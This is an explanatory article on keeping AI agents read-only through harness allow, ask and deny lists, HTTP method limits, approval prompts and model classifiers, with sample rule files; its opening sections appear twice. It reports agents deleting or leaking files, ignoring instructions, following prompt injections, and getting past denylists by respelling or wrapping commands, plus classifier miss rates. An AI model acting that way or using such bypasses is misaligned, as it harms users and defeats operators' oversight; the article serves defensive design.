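# Keeping AI agents read-only with shell command lists and HTTP method limits

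## What read-only operation means for an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a web client or a shell (the program that runs typed commands on a computer). Companies use agents to write software and to find out why running software has broken. Much of the work of finding faults consists of reading logs, listing what runs where, and checking which code changed recently. An operator who wants an agent to inspect a system without the risk of changing it can try to keep the agent read-only. Two common filters for this are a set of lists that allow or refuse shell commands and a rule that allows only the web request methods meant for reading.

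### How a proposed action comes to run

A language model only writes text, so an ordinary program has to send it the task, read the reply, carry out any actions the reply calls for and send back the results. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls this program the harness, and the name is now fairly standard.

The unit that passes between the two is the tool call, a structured block of text with the name of a tool and the arguments for it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the cycle for the company's Claude models:

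1. The harness sends the model the task, along with a description of each tool.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls and stops.
3. The harness runs each call and records the output.
4. The harness sends the conversation back with the output added, and the model either makes another call or gives its answer.

In the sample exchange in Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a user asks for a list of the Python files in a folder, and the model replies with the tool name `bash` and one argument, the command `ls *.py`. The command has not run yet. Joshi calls this kind of reply "a request, not a decision", and the harness can run the command, refuse it or hold it until a person approves.

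A check can happen between steps 2 and 3. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, describe the usual arrangement as three lists. The denylist covers what the harness always refuses, the allowlist covers what it runs without asking, and the ask-list covers everything else, which goes to a person or a second model to judge.

It matters that ordinary code does this checking, because telling the model "do not change anything" only affects what it tries to do. Anthropic says in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that the harness enforces the permission rules and that instructions in a prompt don't change them. There is decent evidence that instructions alone are too weak. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from 13 harnesses, between February 2024 and March 2026.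 In 56 of them, the model had failed to follow an explicit instruction from the user. Sometimes the model ignored the instruction, and in other cases the harness had dropped it when shortening a long conversation.

### Fixed tools and the shell

How much the harness can check depends on what the tool accepts. Docker's *Fetch Tool* documents a simple tool that retrieves web addresses for an agent. The tool sends only GET requests, the kind a browser sends to load a page, and the model cannot attach a request body or choose another method. The tool's developer therefore fixed the range of possible actions in advance. File tools that come with a harness offer similar control, because the harness opens the file and can check the path against its rules first.

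A shell tool's main input is a single field of free text, which is a small program. It can start any software installed on the machine, feed the output of one command into another, set variables and loop. The software it starts is not part of the harness, so before the command runs, the harness can check only the command's text.

Agents routinely combine commands in a single shell call. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) ran two models on two sets of office tasks, one simulating a software company and the other covering banking, consulting and legal work. When the agents had only a shell, at least 94% of their shell calls in each set contained a pipe, a loop, a second line or another sign of composition. The median call on the software-company tasks contained four commands. A filter that can judge only one plain command at a time would therefore be of little use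 for most of these agents' shell calls.

Rules that cover only the fixed tools or only the shell also leave a gap. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, a rule covered the harness's own file tools but not the shell, so an agent that could not read or write a file with those tools could still do it through the shell.

Agents are given a shell mostly because they do better with it. Mak and colleagues compared the shell with a catalogue of fixed tools. Agents with only the shell scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher on the software-company tasks and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on the professional ones, while using 19–72% fewer tokens (the units of text that providers bill for). They also tried having the model write a program that can call only the fixed tools. This generally did worse than the shell, though they still recommend it where security policy requires a closed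 catalogue.

These results probably overstate the case for giving a shell to a read-only agent. The software-company benchmark came without fixed tools, so the researchers built 60, and a better set might have closed some of the gap. Its tasks also involve a lot of writing and coordinating. An agent that only needs a dozen kinds of lookup could plausibly get by with a dozen fixed tools. Still, people do give such agents shells, and command lists have to work when they do.

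### Three promises in one word

"Read-only" can promise at least three things:

- Files on the machine where the agent runs do not change.
- Remote systems, such as a cluster of servers or a code-hosting site, do not change.
- Private data does not leave for somewhere it should not go.

An agent can keep any one of these and break another. A command that shuts down a remote service may leave every local file unchanged. A command that prints a password file changes nothing, but it puts the password in the conversation, and a later request could send it to an outsider, which security people call exfiltration.

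Command lists and method limits are meant to keep the first two promises. A read-only command is one that the harness classes as changing nothing, given its arguments. Limiting an agent to HTTP methods for reading blocks requests to create, change or delete something on a server. Neither checks whether the data is private or where it goes next.

The documentation for HolmesGPT, an open-source agent that investigates faults on Kubernetes (software for running programs across a cluster of machines), shows the difference. Its *Bash Toolset* page describes two built-in allowlists. The narrower one is for ordinary computers and leaves out `cat`, the standard command for printing a file, because on someone's laptop it could print login keys. The wider one includes `cat` and is meant for containers, stripped-down environments with little on disk worth stealing. Since `cat` is no more able to change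 things on a laptop than in a container, the developers were addressing the third promise, which they had to handle by hand, command by command.

Zhong and colleagues give a rough idea of how much each promise matters in practice for files. Among the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved writes, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. An agent that could not change files would therefore have avoided most of these cases. I would not read the 17% as the true share of leaks, though.

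## What read-only operation means for an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a web client or a shell (the program that runs typed commands on a computer). Companies use agents to write software and to find out why running software has broken. Much of the work of diagnosing a failure is reading logs, listing what runs where, and checking which code changed recently. An operator who wants an agent to do this without risking changes to the systems it inspects can try to keep it read-only. Two common filters for this are lists that allow or refuse shell commands and a rule that allows only the web request methods meant for reading.

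### How a proposed action comes to run

A language model only writes text. An ordinary program has to send it the task, read the reply, carry out any actions the reply specifies, and send back the results. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls this program the harness.

What passes between the two is the tool call, a structured block of text with the name of a tool and the arguments for it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the cycle for the company's Claude models:

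1. The harness sends the model the task, along with a description of each tool.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls and stops.
3. The harness runs each call and records the output.
4. The harness sends the conversation back with the output added, and the model either makes another call or gives its answer.

In the sample exchange in Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a user asks for a list of the Python files in a folder, and the model replies with the tool name `bash` and one argument, the command `ls *.py`. The command has not run yet. Joshi calls this kind of reply "a request, not a decision", and the harness can run it, refuse it or hold it until a person approves.

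A check can therefore go between steps 2 and 3. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as three lists. The harness always refuses what is on the denylist and runs what is on the allowlist without approval. Everything else is on the ask-list and goes to a person or to a second model acting as judge.

It matters that ordinary code does this checking, because telling the model "do not change anything" only affects what it tries to do. Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, where the harness enforces the permission rules and no instruction in a prompt alters them. There is decent evidence that instructions alone are too weak. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents in 13 harnesses misusing their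 access to files. In 56 of them, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction from the user. Sometimes the model ignored the instruction, and in other cases the harness had dropped it while condensing a long conversation.

### Fixed tools and the shell

How much the harness can check depends on what the tool accepts. Docker's *Fetch Tool* describes a tool that retrieves web addresses for an agent using only GET requests, the kind a browser sends to load a page. The model can't attach a request body or choose another method, so the tool's developer has limited the possible actions in advance. File tools that come with a harness offer similar control, because the harness opens the file itself and can check the path against its rules first.

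A shell tool, by contrast, takes as its main input a single field of free text, which is a small program. The program can start any software installed on the machine, feed the output of one command into another, set variables and loop. The harness does not implement the software that the program starts, so it can check little more than the command's text before running it.

Agents often combine several commands in one shell call. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on two sets of office tasks, one simulating a software company and the other covering banking, consulting and legal work. When the agents had only a shell, at least 94% of their shell calls on either set contained a pipe, a loop, a second line or some other sign of composition. On the software-company tasks, the median call contained four commands. A filter that can check only one plain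 command at a time would be of little use for most of these calls.

Restricting only the fixed tools or only the shell also leaves a gap. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the rules on the harness's own file tools did not apply to the shell, so an agent that could not read or change a file with those tools could do it through the shell.

The main reason not to take the shell away is that agents do better with it. Mak and colleagues compared the shell with a catalogue of fixed tools. The shell alone scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher on the software-company tasks and 4.8 to 7.4 points higher on the professional ones, while using 19–72% fewer tokens (the units of text that providers bill for). They also tested a compromise in which the model writes a program that can call only the fixed tools. It scored below the shell throughout, but they still recommend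 it where security policy requires a closed catalogue.

These results may overstate the case for giving a shell to a read-only agent. The software-company benchmark had no catalogue of fixed tools, so the researchers built their own with 60 tools, and a better catalogue might have closed some of the gap. Many of the tasks also involve writing and coordinating. An agent that needs only a dozen kinds of lookup could plausibly get by with a dozen fixed tools. Still, people do give read-only agents shells, and command lists have to work for those agents.

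### Three promises in one word

"Read-only" can promise at least three things:

- Files on the machine where the agent runs do not change.
- Remote systems, such as a cluster of servers or a code-hosting site, do not change.
- Private data does not leave for somewhere it should not go.

An agent can leave local files unchanged and still alter a remote system or expose private data. For example, a command that shuts down a remote service may not change any local files. A command that prints a password file changes nothing, but it puts the password in the conversation, and a later request could send it to an outsider. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration.

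Command lists and method limits are meant to keep the first two promises. For a harness, a read-only command is one that it classes as changing nothing when run with the given arguments. Limiting an agent to HTTP methods for reading blocks requests to create, change or delete something on a server. Neither control checks whether the data the agent reads is private or where that data goes next.

The documentation for HolmesGPT shows the difference. HolmesGPT is an open-source agent that investigates faults on Kubernetes, software that companies use to run programs across a cluster of machines. Its *Bash Toolset* page describes two built-in allowlists. The narrower one is safe on ordinary computers and leaves out `cat`, the standard command for printing a file, because on someone's laptop it could print login keys. The wider one includes `cat` and is meant for containers, isolated environments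 that here hold only a minimal set of files. `cat` changes nothing in either place. The developers left it out of the narrower list to keep the third promise, and they had to make such decisions by hand for each command.

Zhong and colleagues give a rough idea of how much each promise matters for files. Among the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved writes, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets, so an agent that could not change files would have avoided most of these cases. The true share of leaks is probably higher than 17%, since people are more likely to notice a missing folder than a copied key. In 8% of the reports where the researchers could tell whether the affected user found out, the user never did, and those were typically silent thefts of credentials. Leaks are also harder to repair, because a backup can restore a deleted file, but a leaked key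 has to be replaced and may already have been used. The study covers file access only, so it gives no comparable figure for changes to remote systems.

### Prompt injection and the attacker

Most of the harm in those reports began with ordinary mistakes. The model took a wrong action in 130 of the 290, such as deleting files the user had asked it to archive. Another 21 involved prompt injection, in which text in a file, web page or tool result gets the agent to follow an outsider's instructions.

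Prompt injection is possible because of step 4 in the cycle above. Whatever a tool returns goes into the same conversation as the user's request, and the model can fail to tell which parts are instructions and which are only material to read. In the cases Zhong and colleagues found, the hostile text was in project files, web pages and bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. A read-only agent is no less exposed than any other, because the text gets in when the agent reads it.

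Chen and Lin turn this into a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants and can do, and it suits read-only agents well:

- The attacker wants a specific harmful effect, such as stealing credentials or destroying data.
- The attacker has no shell on the machine. Someone who did could skip the agent and its filters entirely.
- The attacker knows the rules in full, denylist included. Projects often store these lists alongside their source code, so this is realistic.
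- The attacker can dictate which commands the agent proposes.

The last assumption is the most debatable, since real injections often fail and most attackers are better described as influencing the model than dictating to it. But the filter is meant for cases where the model has already gone wrong. If an operator could rely on the model to refuse hostile instructions, the filter would only need to catch accidents, which is much easier. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, makes the same distinction, describing the refusal of commands by their wording as a guard against accidents that offers no security against a determined process. A filter can be well worth having to catch accidents even if it can't stop such a process.

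Chen and Lin assume that the filter's code has no bugs, which makes their argument about denylists stronger, and they exclude attacks that bypass the shell tool. Anyone relying on a read-only agent has to account for both filter bugs and these attacks, including whatever the agent can send through a web client.

### An agent that investigates a failing service

Suppose a company's payment service starts returning errors. The company has an agent that is allowed to list and describe the resources in its Kubernetes cluster, read the service's logs and view pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The agent is also allowed to query an internal status API, a web address that reports on the health of the company's systems.

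The shell half of this example comes from two real rules that OpenAI (2026) published in an account of how it runs its coding agent Codex internally. One allows the subcommands `get`, `describe` and `logs` of `kubectl`, the command-line program for Kubernetes. The other allows `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, two commands of GitHub's command-line program, `gh`. The status API resembles a connector in the HolmesGPT documentation, whose sample configuration permits only GET requests to one group of paths on one named host.

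Here is what the agent should and should not be able to do.

| Action | Allowed? | Promise at stake |
|---|---|---|
| List and describe running programs and other cluster resources | Yes | Private data, if a description contains any |
| Read the service's logs | Yes | Private data, if the logs contain any |
| List and view pull requests | Yes | None in the ordinary case |
| Query the status API with GET | Yes, on the named host and paths | Private data, if the request carries any |
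| Restart, resize, reconfigure or delete anything in the cluster | No | Remote systems |
| Comment on, merge or close a pull request | No | Remote systems |
| Send the status API a request to create or update something | No | Remote systems |
| Edit or delete files on its own machine | No | Local files |
| Read passwords and keys stored in the cluster or on its own machine | No | Private data |
| Send logs or findings to any other host | No | Private data |

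Even the permitted rows give an attacker a way to reach the agent, because it will read both logs and pull requests. An outsider who can send requests to the payment service may be able to put a sentence of their choosing into its logs, and a stranger can open a pull request on a public repository.

OpenAI's two rules also cover less of the table than they seem to. The `kubectl` rule lists three subcommands but doesn't restrict which resources they can be used on, so on its own it would let the agent read the passwords stored in the cluster. A separate control has to prevent that. HolmesGPT's sample configuration adds two deny entries for secrets, and HolmesGPT's *Kubernetes Permissions* recommends giving the agent's account read access only to non-sensitive resources. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, an "allow" in Codex lets a matching command run not only without a prompt but also outside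 the sandbox, the limits that the operating system otherwise puts on what a process can reach.

An agent also needs a rule for commands that nobody has listed. By default, HolmesGPT asks a person before it resizes a service, which works when someone is there to answer. An agent started by an alert at three in the morning has nobody to ask, and products differ on what happens then. In Azure SRE Agent, a product for the same kind of work, an action marked "ask" waits for approval in one mode and is approved automatically in autonomous mode, according to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*. Joshi argues for the opposite default, in which an unattended agent immediately refuses anything that would have needed a person's approval. The agent in the table needs Joshi's default. Under Microsoft's autonomous mode, its operator would have to deny the forbidden actions outright, because marking them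 "ask" would let them through.

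## How allow, ask and deny lists decide on a command

To enforce the table above, an operator has to turn it into rules that a program can apply to a line of text. The simplest case is a single plain command such as `kubectl get pods`, which lists the running programs in a cluster (Kubernetes groups them into units called pods). The harness decides on it in five steps:

1. The model's tool call gives the harness the command as text.
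2. The harness normalises the text, stripping or regrouping parts that should not affect the decision.
3. It compares the result with the pattern in each rule.
4. If rules with different decisions match, an order of precedence settles which one counts.
5. The harness runs the command, refuses it or asks for approval. If no rule matched, a default decides which.

Products differ in every step after the first, so two rules that look alike can permit different things.

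### Matching text and matching arguments

Claude Code compares a shell rule, such as `Bash(kubectl get *)`, with the text of the command. It first strips wrappers such as `timeout`, which only run another command under some condition, so the rule also covers `timeout 30 kubectl get pods`. A command line can also set environment variables, which are named values for the program it starts. Claude Code ignores all of these settings when it checks deny and ask rules, but only a few known to be safe when it checks allow rules. An unfamiliar setting can therefore prevent automatic approval, but it can't stop a deny rule from matching.

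Codex compares lists of arguments instead of text. It splits a command into the arguments that the program would receive from the operating system, so `kubectl get pods` becomes `["kubectl", "get", "pods"]`. A rule is also a list, and each element is either one word or a set of alternatives. A rule P₁, …, Pₖ matches a command a₁, …, aₙ if n ≥ k and aᵢ is one of the words in Pᵢ for every i from 1 to k. Arguments after position k don't affect the match.

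Harnesses use four kinds of pattern:

- An exact pattern covers one command. In Claude Code, any rule without a `*` works this way.
- A prefix pattern covers every command with a given beginning. Every Codex rule is of this kind, and so are the `commandPrefix` rules that Google's *Policy engine* documents for Gemini CLI, the company's command-line agent.
- A wildcard pattern lets `*` stand for any text, spaces included. Claude Code uses these, as does the open-source agent that OpenCode's *Permissions* describes.
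- A regular expression describes text in a small formal language, which can, for instance, require that nothing follow the last word. Gemini CLI accepts these, and so does Microsoft's code editor VS Code, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

Loose patterns match more commands than their author intended. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(ls *)` has a space before the star, so it covers `ls` with or without arguments but no other program. Without the space, `Bash(ls*)` also covers `lsof`, a different program that lists open files and network connections. Codex avoids this problem because it compares whole words.

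A star in the middle of a rule is riskier. In `Bash(git * main)`, the star can stand for any git subcommand and any option, including one that makes git start another program, even though the rule appears to be about the branch named main. Claude Code warns about allow rules like this when it starts. Codex can't express such a rule, which prevents the mistake but also means that no Codex rule can test for a word whose position varies.

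Gemini CLI tests a regular expression against a structured record that contains the command, so a pattern that begins with `^`, the usual symbol for the start of the text, will generally fail to match. If the pattern is in a deny rule, its author may not notice until the command it was meant to block runs.

Codex can catch some slips of this sort by checking a rule against sample commands when it loads the file. A rule can list commands it should cover under `match` and commands it shouldn't under `not_match`. In OpenAI's sample, a rule for `gh pr view` lists `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888` under `not_match`, because an option comes between `pr` and `view`. The command `codex execpolicy check` shows the result of applying the rules to any given command. These tests cover only the cases that the author thinks of, but writing down a few near misses is probably the easiest way to check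 a rule file.

### Which rule wins, and what happens without one

Suppose the operator allows `kubectl get` and denies `kubectl get secrets`, and the agent proposes `kubectl get secrets`. Both rules match. Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and stops at the first match, however specific the other rules are. Codex collects every match and applies the strictest, ranking `forbidden` above `prompt` and `prompt` above `allow`. For a single command, both procedures apply the strictest decision among the matching rules, so both harnesses refuse this one.

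| Harness | When matching rules disagree | When no rule matches a shell command |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The strictest decision counts | Depends on the mode: asks a person, asks a model or refuses |
| Codex | The strictest decision counts | Runs it inside the sandbox or asks, depending on the approval policy |
| Gemini CLI | The rule with the highest priority number counts | Asks, or refuses if nobody is there to answer |
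| OpenCode | The last matching rule counts | Asks, but the shipped policy contains a rule that allows everything |
| VS Code (Copilot agent) | Ask beats allow, and no rule can refuse | Built-in rules run some commands and ask about the rest |

Because Claude Code and Codex take the strictest decision, an operator cannot deny all of `kubectl` and then make an exception for `get`. The broad denial would override the exception, so the operator has to leave the rest of `kubectl` unlisted and rely on the default.

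Gemini CLI and OpenCode let an allow rule override a deny rule. Gemini CLI computes each rule's priority by dividing the author's own number, from 0 to 999, by 1,000 and adding a base number for the rule's source. The base is 4 for a user's rules and 5 for an administrator's, so a user's rule can never outrank an administrator's. Within one source, a narrow allow rule can outrank a broad deny rule if its author gives it a higher number. OpenCode goes only by the order of the rules, so a broad allow rule placed after a narrow deny rule silently cancels it. Because OpenCode appends each agent's own rules after the global ones, an agent's configuration can undo a global deny rule. OpenCode has a separate kind of policy for denials that must hold.

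In Claude Code, an ask rule can narrow a broad allow rule. According to Docker's *Permissions*, Docker's agent checks deny, then allow, then ask, so the same pair of rules would let the command run without a prompt. VS Code's runtime can approve a command it considers read-only or sandboxed before it consults the rules, in which case no rule can force a prompt.

The default for commands that no rule matches matters more to a read-only agent than any of this, since an operator can list a dozen commands for reading but not every command that might change something. Gemini CLI's default suits an unattended agent because it treats "ask" as "deny" when nobody is there to answer. OpenCode's documented default is to ask, but it almost never applies because every agent starts with a policy whose first rule allows every action. This is true even of its planning agent, whose extra rules deny most file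 edits but don't restrict shell commands.

In Claude Code, the permission mode sets the default. Manual mode asks a person, auto mode has a model decide, and `dontAsk` mode denies anything that would otherwise need a prompt. Operators can't always choose the mode. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes routines, which are unattended runs on Anthropic's cloud that normally start in auto mode. If a command in a routine matches an ask rule, the run stops at a prompt until someone opens the session.

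Codex handles an unlisted command differently, based on two settings described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The sandbox mode limits what a command can touch, and the approval policy determines when Codex must ask for approval. Under the usual `on-request` policy, an unlisted command runs inside the sandbox, by default without network access, and Codex asks only if the command needs access beyond the sandbox. Under the stricter `untrusted` policy, Codex runs known-safe reading commands automatically and asks about the rest. Under `never`, Codex doesn't ask, and the command gets only the access the sandbox permits.

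### Rules for the failing service

For the agent that investigates the payment service, the Claude Code version of the rule file could look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(kubectl get *)",
      "Bash(kubectl describe *)",
      "Bash(kubectl logs *)",
      "Bash(gh pr view *)",
      "Bash(gh pr list *)"
    ],
    "deny": [
      "Bash(kubectl get secret*)",
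      "Bash(kubectl describe secret*)",
      "Bash(kubectl delete *)",
      "Bash(gh pr merge *)",
      "Read(~/.ssh/**)",
      "Read(~/.kube/**)"
    ],
    "defaultMode": "dontAsk"
  }
}
```

The secret rules leave out the space before the star so that they cover both `secret` and `secrets`. Leaving it out would be a mistake in an allow rule, but in a deny rule it only blocks a little more than necessary. `dontAsk` would refuse `kubectl delete` even without a deny rule, but the rule is there in case someone later starts the agent in a mode that sends unlisted commands to a person or a model. The two `Read` rules stop Claude Code's file tools, and file commands such as `cat`, from reading login keys. `kubectl` can still open its own login file, because the harness doesn't apply these rules to files that other programs open themselves.

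The Codex version builds on the two allow rules that OpenAI published from its own configuration:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["kubectl", ["get", "describe", "logs"]],
    decision = "allow",
    match = ["kubectl get pods", "kubectl logs payments-1"],
    not_match = ["kubectl rollout restart deployment payments"],
)
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["kubectl", ["get", "describe"], ["secret", "secrets"]],
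    decision = "forbidden",
    justification = "Secrets are off limits. Use the service's logs.",
    match = ["kubectl get secrets"],
)
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["kubectl", "delete"],
    decision = "forbidden",
)
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
    decision = "allow",
)
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", "merge"],
    decision = "forbidden",
)
```

Two settings in Codex's main configuration file complete it: `sandbox_mode = "read-only"` and `approval_policy = "never"`. These are the outcomes for six commands:

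| Command | Rules that match | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| `kubectl get pods` | Allow | Runs it | Runs it outside the sandbox |
| `kubectl get secrets` | Allow and deny | Refuses | Refuses |
| `kubectl delete pod payments-1` | Deny | Refuses | Refuses |
| `kubectl rollout restart deployment payments` | None | Refuses | Keeps it in the sandbox, where it can't reach the cluster |
| `gh pr --repo acme/payments view 812` | None | Refuses | Keeps it in the sandbox, where it can't reach GitHub |
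| `cat service.log` | None | Runs it as a built-in read-only command | Runs it inside the sandbox |

The `gh` command in the fifth row is harmless and fails only because an option comes before `view`. The agent can fix this by moving the option. The position of an option can also make a deny rule miss a harmful command, which is worse. The secret rules above don't cover every way to get a secret with `kubectl`, so the agent's account still needs limits.

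In Codex, "allow" means running a command outside the sandbox, so the Codex file is a list of exemptions. `kubectl` and `gh` need an exemption to reach the network. `cat` doesn't need one, so an allow rule for it would only remove protection. An operator could instead open the sandbox's network to the cluster, but then every unlisted `kubectl` command could reach the cluster too, including the restart in the fourth row.

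The file's location also matters, because if a code repository could supply its own allow rules, anyone able to change the repository could widen what the agent may do. Claude Code therefore applies a project's allow rules only after a person accepts a dialog marking the folder as trusted, but it applies the project's deny and ask rules at once. Scripted runs never show this dialog, so this agent's rules belong in the operator's own settings or in administrator-managed settings, which no other level can override. Codex also loads a project's rules only if the project is trusted.

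### Approval fatigue

If an operator changed the default from refusing to prompting, whether a command runs would depend on whoever answers the prompt. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were routine. An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding task, the testers saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts, as one would expect if people stop reading. The testers were working in a test environment rather than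 on their own projects and had less to lose than someone guarding a production system, so 13.6% may understate how often people refuse in real work. The low stakes less easily explain the decline over a session.

Users seem able to pay attention when a question deserves it. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of permission requests.

Fatigue also changes the lists, because a prompt usually offers to remember the answer. In OpenCode, choosing "Allow always" for `git status --short` can save a rule for every `git status` command. That rule is harmless, but people also write much broader ones to stop the prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow rule by hand. It counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% with a rule for a script interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.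 A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

### A model as the approver

Vendors have responded by having a second model review commands that would otherwise require the user's approval. Claude Code does this in auto mode, the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans since August 2026. Deny, ask and allow rules still apply first, but Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code. File edits inside the project go ahead without review. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a model that labels each action safe or unsafe.

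The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness withholds the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue its way to an approval. It also withholds the output of tools, since that is where injected instructions would be. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, a second stage considers the same material again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic published error rates for both:

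| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real cases of an overeager agent | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn a block, so it reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from just 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

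Other tests produced very different results. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, the classifier missed 12% of them, then 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a harsher test on 128 deliberately ambiguous infrastructure tasks, where auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions were file edits, which never reach the classifier.

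Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran auto mode with a different company's model as the classifier. On 682 shell tasks with a hidden hazard, harm occurred in 14.8%, against 19.7% for the same agent with no approver, though the comparison is loose because the two runs used different harnesses. On 102 further tasks, the researchers put the harm inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, such as a deployment program that also overwrites source code. Harm then occurred in 62.7% of tasks, against 71.6% without an approver. It fell to 6.9% when they gave the same model a record of what each command had done in a trial run, so most of the approver's failures came from a lack of information.

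This weakness matters less for an agent that runs only `kubectl` and `gh` than for one that runs a project's own scripts. Attacks through injected text are a bigger worry for the `kubectl` and `gh` agent. In published tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. That result is weak evidence of how much the classifier adds, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with no approver.

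Codex has a comparable reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews actions at the sandbox boundary in place of the user. Sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval, and the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it receives. If the review hits an error or times out, the action does not run. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer can still make mistakes and is not a deterministic guarantee.

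These approvers also apply a somewhat different test from the one the operator of a read-only agent needs. Claude Code's classifier checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. An engineer who types "get payments working again" might seem to have authorised a restart, which the operator wanted to rule out. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems. An agent that only investigates doesn't need to make such changes, so the operator can keep refusal as the default.

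## Why denylists miss commands

The two rule files above block or contain anything that no rule covers, so their deny rules are mostly a backup. Many people instead rely on a denylist, letting the agent run any shell command except the few they consider dangerous, such as `rm`, which deletes files.

A denylist works badly because it blocks particular commands when its author wants to prevent an effect. Someone who denies `rm` wants to keep their files, but many other programs on the same machine can delete files in normal use, and the denylist stops only the ones its author thought of.

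An allowlist can have gaps too, but they do less harm. When a harmless command is missing from an allowlist, the harness refuses it or asks about it, and someone soon notices and adds it. But a denylist lets through any harmful command it omits, and there may be no sign of the gap until the command has done its damage.

### Different spellings and different programs

Some commands get past a deny rule because the agent writes them in a form the rule doesn't recognise. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a bug report on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, a user had denied `npm`, which runs JavaScript projects, because the agent kept starting an unwanted server. Nobody was attacking the system, but the agent still started the server by running the command with a variable setting in front of it.

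Researchers at the security company Backslash found that disguising a denied command's text, or putting the command in a script, also defeated Cursor's denylist. According to The Hacker News (2025), Cursor responded by replacing the denylist with an allowlist. A copy of Cursor's documentation from Tech Dev Notes (2026) describes even the current approval modes, which range from a simple allowlist to a reviewing model, as "best-effort guardrails".

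A harness can prevent many of these failures by normalising commands better. For instance, Claude Code's deny rules already ignore variable assignments. But Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

Better matching doesn't help when the agent uses a different program with the same effect as the blocked one, because the rule already works as written. Chen and Lin measured this problem.

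### What it means to block an operation

Their main example is the denylist of an open-source project on GitHub:

```json
"deny": [
  "cat *.env*",
  "head *.env*",
  "tail *.env*",
  "less *.env*",
  "more *.env*",
  "grep *.env*"
]
```

Files with names like `.env` hold a program's settings, often including passwords and keys. All six commands can print some or all of a file, so the author clearly wanted to stop the agent from reading these files. But standard Linux comes with many other programs that can print a file, including some made mainly for other purposes, and none of them are on the list.

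To count gaps like this, Chen and Lin define what a denylist blocks in terms of effects:

- A deny rule is a function r(c, a) that takes a command c with its arguments a and returns true or false. A denylist L is a set of these rules, and it blocks a command if at least one rule returns true.
- An operation o is a function from one state of the machine to another. A command performs o if running it takes the machine from state s to state o(s). Two very different programs perform the same operation if they leave the same result behind.
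- L blocks o if it blocks at least one command that performs o.
- L fully blocks o if it blocks o and there is no command on the machine that performs o and gets past L.
- L incompletely blocks o if it blocks at least one command that performs o and misses at least one other.

In set notation, let P be the set of commands, with their arguments, that perform o on a given machine, and let B be the set of commands that L blocks. L blocks o if P ∩ B is not empty. The block is full if P is a subset of B and incomplete otherwise.

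The `.env` list incompletely blocks the operation "print the contents of `.env`". It doesn't block "print the contents of `README`" at all, but this isn't a gap under the definitions, because the list's author presumably didn't object to that operation.

The study covers seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions, and changing the owner or group. Moving a file counts as a copy followed by a deletion. Running code isn't on the list because it has no single effect that a test could look for.

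### How ShellSieve finds the gaps

Chen and Lin built a program called ShellSieve to work out which operations a command can perform. It goes through three stages for each command:

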